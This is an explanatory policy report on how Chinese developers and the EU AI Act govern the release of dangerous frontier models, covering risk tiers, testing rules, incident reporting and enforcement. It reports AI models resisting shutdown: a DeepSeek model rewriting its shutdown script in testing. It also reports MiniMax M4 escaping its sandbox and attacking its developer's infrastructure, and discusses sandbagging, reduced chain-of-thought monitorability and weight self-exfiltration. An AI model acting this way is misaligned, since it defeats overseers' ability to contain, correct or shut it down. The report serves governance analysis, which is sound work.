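For now, the decision to publish a dangerous model is mainly its developer's. Several Chinese companies became more careful in autumn 2026.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. On 10 September, Concordia AI described the release as staged, and the weights were public by 22 October. A staged release can give a developer time to see how people misuse a model while the developer can still change the filters, block accounts or cancel the next stage. The delay is most useful for finding problems that ordinary users run into within a few weeks. It is less useful against skilled attackers, because one who finds a way to misuse the model has a strong reason to hide it until the weights are public.

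#### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are almost the same four risks as in the EU's Code of Practice. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company now approves hosted services and open weights separately, so it may judge a model safe enough to offer on its website but not to release for download.

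DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. Tendencies matter because a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to is less worrying than one that does so unprompted. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without the service's guardrails.

DeepSeek then compares the model in each area with the strongest open-weights model available and the leading models that companies offer only as a service. Based on the result, it places the model in one of three tiers.

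| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

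The red lines are levels of danger that DeepSeek has decided a release must not reach. Its policy refers to categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, a voluntary document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to the news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

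Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L1, one that scores 65 is in L2, and one that scores 85 is in L3. These levels assume that a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one. That is often true, and sorting models this way saves the company months of work on models that do not change the risk.

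A weakness of this policy is that the reference models change. Once DeepSeek publishes the model that scored 65, its next model with a score of 64 falls into L1. If a less careful competitor publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek could then publish one that scores 74 without the extra analysis. Even if every developer followed a policy like this, the most dangerous capability available to download could still increase with successive releases. The tiers would not identify this danger, so developers would have to rely on the basic safety assessments to do so.

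Comparing a model with only one other also leaves out the benefit to an attacker of having several to choose from. A second model with slightly lower scores might be cheaper to run or easier to retrain for an attack. Testing without the service's guardrails may not show the worst case either, because an attacker could also train the model to stop refusing. A developer that wants to know the worst case should do the same training and test the result before releasing the weights.

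The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The committee might stop a release that one team is too keen on, but all the teams work for a company that gains from releasing models. The record of an L3 model's safety margin is internal, so outsiders can't check the calculation. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy is only days old, so there is no hard case to judge it by yet.

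#### MiniMax M4

MiniMax went further with M4 and withheld some of its capabilities. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, gives the company's account of what M4 did during testing and training:

- It broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks.
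- It found and patched numerous serious and previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software.
- It combined several vulnerabilities to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and to gain greater control over an outside computer. It also attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure.

The company strengthened its internal security as a result. It says it has restricted some capabilities in the general version of M4 and will provide them only to a few compliant research institutions in China.

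The national standard measures none of these abilities. The attack on MiniMax's infrastructure also happened before any release, when ethics review is the main check. A committee that approves a project on paper is unlikely to foresee a sandbox escape.

How well the restriction works depends on how MiniMax made it. Filters and trained refusals would give little protection if the company published the weights. A version that never learned to find security flaws would be safer to publish but difficult to make, since finding flaws takes many of the same skills as writing good software.

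MiniMax deserves some credit for disclosing results it could easily have kept to itself. But the company itself decided what to withhold and who may have it, and no law required it to do either. Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly announced new restrictions too. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that the trend means "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" and that companies are not abandoning open source.

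### Independent tests of Chinese models

Concordia AI evaluates models independently of their developers through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

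A risk index is a score built from test results, so if it triples, the chance of a disaster has not necessarily tripled. A change in the tests can also move the score even when the models stay the same. The rise is still worrying, especially alongside what MiniMax found in M4. It also fits the difference between the two kinds of risk. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, but refusals are little help if the model itself does something nobody asked for.

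When Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in late November, the model tried to rewrite the script that was supposed to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that this happened in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with its filters active.

The filters therefore prevented about 70% of the attempts. The 12% rate is more relevant to people using DeepSeek's website, and the 40% rate to people running downloaded weights. Even 12% is high for a behaviour that should never occur. An attempt in a test is not a successful escape, and the rate could be very different in ordinary use. But the gap between the two rates is a good reason to approve weights separately from the service, as DeepSeek did in its policy about a week later.

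Concordia AI can publish results like these, but it can't make a developer delay a release.

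## Assessing systemic risk under the EU AI Act

Concordia AI tests for dangerous capabilities voluntarily, but in the EU the law requires the developer to do so. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks to the Union; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The article doesn't specify which tests to use or what results are acceptable. For those details, most leading developers rely on the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

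Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories and note that Meta declined, though Meta must still satisfy Article 55. The Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how their own measures satisfy the article, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may ask these companies for more information and more access to their models.

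Sources disagree about whether following the Code creates a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) say it does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that only official European technical standards create that presumption, and that a company can only use the Code to help demonstrate compliance. This second reading fits the Code better, because the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore complete every step below and still breach the Act.

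In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting say they assumed 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Model A's developer is only just over the compute threshold but faces a procedure designed for the largest laboratories. The Code does simplify some steps for small and medium-sized companies.

### Writing a framework with risk tiers

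A signatory starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce risk across its models. The most important part of the framework is a set of risk tiers, each linking a level of capability to the safeguards that a model at that level would need.

For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. For example, a tier could be "completes at least half of these 50 intrusion tasks without help", but "good at hacking" would be too vague. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached, so the developer always has to describe in advance what a more dangerous model could do.

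In the framework, the company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The framework also lists trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the company will run quick automated tests. The company does the full assessment later, before release, and can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

METR (2025) has published a free template for such a document, with sample wording, but companies write their own tiers. These are hard to compare, and the same label can mean different things at two companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks cover similar risks using different scales. One company, Magic, uses benchmark scores to decide when to begin testing for dangerous capabilities. Another sorts models into "low risk", "risk identified" and "high risk", and does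 not deploy those in the last group.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess the four risks below, even if it believes its own model doesn't pose them. The scenarios in the last column are examples, because the Code leaves developers to write their own.

| Risk | What the Code covers | An example scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Making attacks or accidents easier or more damaging | A graduate student gets step-by-step help growing a dangerous virus |
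| Loss of control | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | A model copies its weights to an outside server to avoid replacement |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | A ransomware gang uses the model to break into a hospital network |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | A campaign holds millions of personalised conversations before an election |

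The developer must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

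That test excludes many risks. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly can do harm, but much weaker models do the same, so a developer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension on this point during the drafting. Some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention for threats to fundamental rights, which may already be affecting many vulnerable people. The first group largely got its way, and of the four compulsory risks, only harmful manipulation has a description that mentions fundamental rights.

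### From scenario to estimate

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. The scenarios have a large effect on the tests, because testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenarios could. A developer that considers only amateurs will run a weaker test than one that considers a well-funded criminal group.

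The developer next gathers evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, such as past incidents, forecasts and the abilities of competing models. It then tests the model itself. The Code lists methods such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody thought to look for.

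Finally, the developer traces the steps from the model to the harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Suppose it expects 40 criminal groups a year to try to use its model for a major attack on infrastructure. It thinks that, without safeguards, the model would give each group a 1 in 200 chance of pulling off an attack that would otherwise have failed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is:

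1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 18%

If safeguards stop 90% of the attempts, the chance falls to about 2%.

All these inputs are guesses, and the number of groups is an especially poor one. The calculation is still useful because an official who thinks 40 is too low can redo it with a higher number. However, the Code also allows a developer to express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", which is much harder to check or dispute.

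### Rules for the tests

The Code requires tests to be accurate and reproducible, and to be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Its examples of good practice include using large enough samples, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. The Chinese national standard doesn't require that last precaution.

#### Getting the model's full ability

A capability test is only useful if the model performs at its best. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation, and can involve giving the model more time to reason, better software tools or extra training on the task. Developers must use elicitation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" to reduce the risk of underestimating the model. This can happen because the testers set up the test badly, or because the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call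 sandbagging.

Refusals cause a similar problem. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses how OpenAI scored refusals when testing a model called GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task meant to measure its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task.

The way a tester counts refusals can change a model's score considerably. A model that completes 40 out of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25 scores 40% if refusals count as failures, 53% if the tester leaves them out and 65% if they count as successes. If a tier starts at 50%, the scoring rule would determine which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI chose the cautious option, but testing a version with few guardrails would be better still.

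#### Time, access and expertise

Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a record of designing respected tests, or three years of work in the field. Depending on the test, evaluators may need to see the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought, the working text that many models produce before they answer. They must have enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

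The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a strict minimum, but a developer that allowed only a week would need to explain why.

#### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators must also test the model, under the same rules on time and access. They must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The Code doesn't explain how this applies to ordinary fees. A testing firm probably qualifies if it has many clients and probably doesn't if it earns most of its income from a single laboratory.

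The requirement has two exceptions. One covers a developer that searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It may go ahead without an outside test but must treat the lack of one as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, although a developer with unusually demanding criteria might find nobody who meets them.

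The Code also leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Under the Code, Anthropic could turn down one evaluator as long as it used another that was qualified and independent.

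After release, a signatory must give outside researchers free access to the most capable version of its model and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outside research helps correct a rushed assessment, but only after the model is in use.

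#### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The other exception covers a new model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with the results reported to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, and there must be no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

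The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

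The exception saves a lot of work on small or cheap versions of existing models, where another month of outside testing would reveal little. It is weaker for a long series of updates because the reference model can change, as with DeepSeek's tiers. Each slightly more capable model could undergo a shortened assessment and then become the reference for the next. A developer could guard against this by keeping the same reference model throughout the series.

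If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, which is a long time when the model being assessed is already in public use.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The developer compares its results with the tiers and other criteria in its framework. Under the Code, it may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If four independent risks each have a 2% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 8%.

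The decision must include a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have underestimated its capabilities, and the safeguards may fail. Suppose the developer in the earlier calculation accepts a yearly risk of up to 5%. Its estimate of 2% assumes that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts. If they stop only 70%, the risk rises to 5.8%. The developer would exceed its limit if the safeguards stopped fewer than about 74%, so it should have good evidence that they stop a larger share of attempts by determined attackers.

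The Code sets no size for the margin. The developer must choose one that is "appropriate" and justify it.

If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. Recall is not practical for a model that has been released openly. The developer then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

#### Safeguards and the release plan

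Safeguards must suit how the developer will distribute the model and be robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code's examples include removing harmful material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. Filtering requests and answers would give little protection in an open release. The developer must also test how well its safeguards work, and do so more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them.

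#### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a signatory must name the attackers that its security is meant to stop. At a minimum, these include insiders and outside groups that are not working for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider.

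Government hackers are not among the attackers named, so a developer has to defend against them only if it expects them to attack, as a leading laboratory surely does.

The security measures include a register of every stored copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff and regular attempts to break in to test the defences. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

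A model is exempt from these security measures if at least one open-weights model is more capable, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. Model A might well qualify, since it would lose the exemption only if no open-weights model, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, were more capable. But a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task. A careful developer would check for that before relaxing its security, especially since Article 55 itself requires adequate protection.

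### Who inside the company answers for risk

A good procedure may fail if the people who want to launch a model also decide whether its tests were good enough. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore divides responsibility into four roles. A company that follows the arrangement below, adapted to its risks, is presumed to have divided responsibility properly.

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A board committee or another independent body |
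| Ownership of the risk | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board |

The head of research is responsible for managing the risk, so can't leave safety to others. The risk officer has no product to launch, and so is freer to object. The auditor checks whether both are following the framework. In a smaller company, one board member may take on most of the oversight.

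The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules using the ordinary meaning of their wording, related law and their purpose, then compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on the division of roles, which it finds most in need of clarification, and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for allocating the roles.

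The report also covers the other two parts of the commitment, resources and risk culture. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer without computing time, for instance, can't repeat a doubtful test. The company must also promote a healthy "risk culture". The Code's signs of one include staff who feel able to raise concerns and no retaliation against those who take them to the authorities.

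Assurance is probably the least developed of the four roles. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that the Code leaves companies to decide who provides it and how to organise it. The paper also finds that assurance at leading AI companies is still largely confined to narrow technical areas. A company could test its model very well but have nobody checking whether managers followed the framework when they approved the launch.

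Published frameworks can be vague about the other roles too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 25% for having a properly resourced executive risk officer. G42 has a governance board of its chief responsible AI officer, general counsel and two others, but the framework mentions no risk officer as such.

### A cyber-offence example: GPT-6 Astra

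OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how these steps can work for a dangerous model. OpenAI uses its own Preparedness Framework, and *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company had explained in July how its safety work fits the Code. The public can follow the release decision through OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and related announcements, but cannot see the confidential report that the Code requires for the AI Office.

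OpenAI's framework has a cyber level called "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra's rating means it can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them. It can do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level of capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The model, Astra, was still in development. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that its results triggered safety protocols and a pause.

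Experts working with Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and the model built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A perfect score shows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure. The expert-led work is better evidence for OpenAI's Critical classification because it involved unreported flaws in real software.

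Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI safeguarded Astra with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of how it uses tools. At launch, OpenAI let the public use Astra for defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but blocked the creation of exploits. A group of testers was to get the advanced cyber abilities first, with wider access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

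OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The Code allows the release of a model that reaches a high tier if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level with a safety margin. The case for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on how well the blocks and monitoring withstand skilled attackers.

Parts of this decision deserve closer examination by the AI Office. Less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release, so outside tests that began only after the warning would have had slightly under 20 business days. Earlier testing may have made up for this.

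Another concern is that Astra's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor, as the system card reports. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend), and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. A model's alignment is much harder to verify than a block on exploit requests, and mistakes about it are more serious in a model that can break into well-protected systems unaided.

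OpenAI may also need to revise the tiers. Critical appears to be the highest cyber level in its framework, and if so, Astra has already reached the top tier. The Code requires a tier that has not been reached, so OpenAI would have to define a level above Critical and how it would respond to it.

Independent evidence on Astra's cyber ability came after the launch. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute reports that both models solved the test, its hardest of this kind so far.

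The result supports OpenAI's choice of tier. It doesn't show whether the release was safe, because the institute switched off the cyber safeguards for the test. To judge that, the AI Office would need results from skilled people attacking the public version over a long period.

### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The most serious objection to this system is that developers set their own risk limits. In the earlier calculation, the developer accepted a 5% yearly chance of a major attack. Another might choose 1% or 20%, and the Code doesn't specify which is right.

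*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers' practices with established risk management, which uses explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and many judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but they don't agree on the baseline. A model may add little risk compared with a competitor's dangerous model but a lot compared with a world without either model.

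CSET agrees that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but sees an important protection in the requirement to set risk tiers in advance, so that a company can't simply relax them when a promising model fails. This is better than deciding case by case, but the protection is limited because a signatory may update its framework and has five business days after approving the change to give the AI Office the new version. A company could therefore relax a tier and release the model before sending in the update. It would have to explain the change in writing, which should discourage the more blatant cases.

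The main reply to the objection is that the AI Office can contest the developer's judgement by demanding documents, running its own tests and asking for changes. That puts the EU ahead of most jurisdictions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions it reviewed require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

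The Office can also rely on some legal standards. Developers must justify their criteria, and the Code defines "appropriate" measures as those "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer that accepted a 20% yearly chance of a major attack would struggle to meet that definition. Signing the Code wouldn't protect the developer, because following the Code doesn't prove compliance with the Act.

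The standards are less helpful in closer cases. The Code defines "best practice" as what the providers of these models accept as best, so a lenient limit starts to look normal if they all adopt it. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice, but it is easier to apply to a testing method than to a moral judgement about how many people a company may put at risk.

Martino Lena argues that many of these judgements, such as counting refusals as successes, are hard to contest because they look like technical details. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make such choices and require them to explain each one. This would make companies easier to compare without forcing them all to make the same choices. The list would be a good addition to the Code, although it wouldn't tell officials which choices to reject.

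The Office also needs staff who can challenge the world's best-funded laboratories. The chairs of the drafting group wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit alone, but the entire Office has little more than that. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. With its present staff, the Office will probably be better at catching a developer whose tests or limits are clearly worse than its competitors' than at challenging a level of risk that all developers accept.

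## Reporting to the AI Office and what it can do

A developer that judges its model's risks acceptable must still explain that judgement to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets out which documents its signatories need to send and when, with most due by the day of release.

### The framework and the model report

Under the Code, a signatory must finalise its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Model A's developer has to notify before training, so its framework is due months before the launch.

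The model report covers a single model and contains most of the evidence:

- how the company built the model, what it can do and how people are likely to use it
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would make that reasoning fail
- the risk scenarios, test results and safeguards
- any reports by outside evaluators, or the reason there are none
- developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a new training method or a chain of thought that people find harder to read

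The company must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These let officials see what the model did, but five samples can miss scoring errors. If testers had wrongly scored 10% of the answers, the chance that the five would include at least one of those answers would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should for a test that decides a model's risk tier.

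A signatory must send the report by the time it places the model on the market. It may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for the release and any changes to the wider risk picture.

If Model A's developer used this option for a launch on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report would be due on 22 March. Until then, officials might have the developer's argument without the test results behind it. That is a large concession for a model with open weights, since thousands of people could download it in the meantime.

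#### Updates

A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen after the company gives the model new tools, after a serious incident or near miss, or after researchers show that one of the tests was unreliable. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

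For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

### Serious incidents

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

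The Act doesn't define undue delay in days, but the Code gives signatories deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
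| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code's list of serious incidents is longer than the Act's. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report one that does little lasting damage.

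Neither list clearly covers a model that does something alarming without hurting anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says such behaviour has "no obvious reporting clock". If an AI agent escapes its test environment but finds nothing to attack, its developer may therefore have no deadline for reporting the escape, even though the next one might do real harm.

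### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the rest, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are better known for other products than for training the most capable models.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who objected to legal uncertainties and to measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". TechInformed noted that the original list of signatories had no Chinese companies, and the current list still has none of the major Chinese developers. If DeepSeek or Moonshot AI offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, it has the same legal duties as OpenAI but has not agreed to meet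 them by following the Code.

Companies can sign the code of practice at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission doesn't prescribe how companies that don't sign should show that they comply. A sensible company would list each duty in Article 55, explain what it does to meet it, and attach evidence that an official could check.

The Act doesn't mention a model report. A non-signatory must notify the Commission of its model and have documentation ready, but officials may have to ask for that documentation before they see any test results. Signing the Code may also lower a fine, because the Commission must take commitments made in the Code into account when it sets the amount.

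### The powers in force since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It can now demand information and test models, and the Commission can request changes and impose fines.

#### Requesting information

*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation that a provider has to keep, plus any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

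#### Evaluating a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the information it has gathered isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the European Commission can demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including the source code, the weights and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It can also set minimum connection speeds, so a company can't frustrate the test by offering a connection too slow to use.

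The Commission may also require the company to stop logging what the testers do. This power is valuable because a developer that could read the testers' questions might train the model to answer them.

#### Requesting changes

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure:

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives;
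2. safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
3. restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties on severe risks. If a developer skipped its risk assessment, the Commission could not use that item to request one. It would have to evaluate the model itself, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, or fine the company for the breach. The drafters may have expected evaluations to fill this gap, but the Commission still cannot use its mildest remedy to enforce the duties on severe risks.

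During a structured dialogue, a company can also offer to add safeguards. The Commission may then make that offer binding and close the matter, which is likely to be quicker than a dispute over a formal request.

#### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, withholds access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure.

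The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while one with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The maximum fine is therefore a much larger share of turnover for a small laboratory than for a large one. For the largest companies, losing access to the EU market may be a more serious threat than a fine.

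Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with trade secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Steps such as an information request restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

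### Does a release need permission?

A developer that has met its duties can release a systemic-risk model in the EU without approval from the AI Office or anyone else. The Act doesn't create a waiting period, and the Code requires the model report only by the time of release.

Some press coverage suggests a stronger system. The summary of *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". This is a possible reading of the law, but Article 92 doesn't mention release. It allows the AI Office to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and doesn't require that model to be on the market already.

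A developer could argue against an early evaluation. The Commission has powers over providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. OpenAI is already one because of its existing products, but a new laboratory working on its first model could argue that it is not. The Act also excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before release. Even if the Commission won these arguments, it would need one of the two grounds in Article 92, so early evaluations would not be routine.

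The implementing regulation goes further than Article 92 by allowing the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie breach, meaning one apparent from the initial evidence. The Commission can therefore stop a launch, but the developer doesn't need permission if the Commission does nothing.

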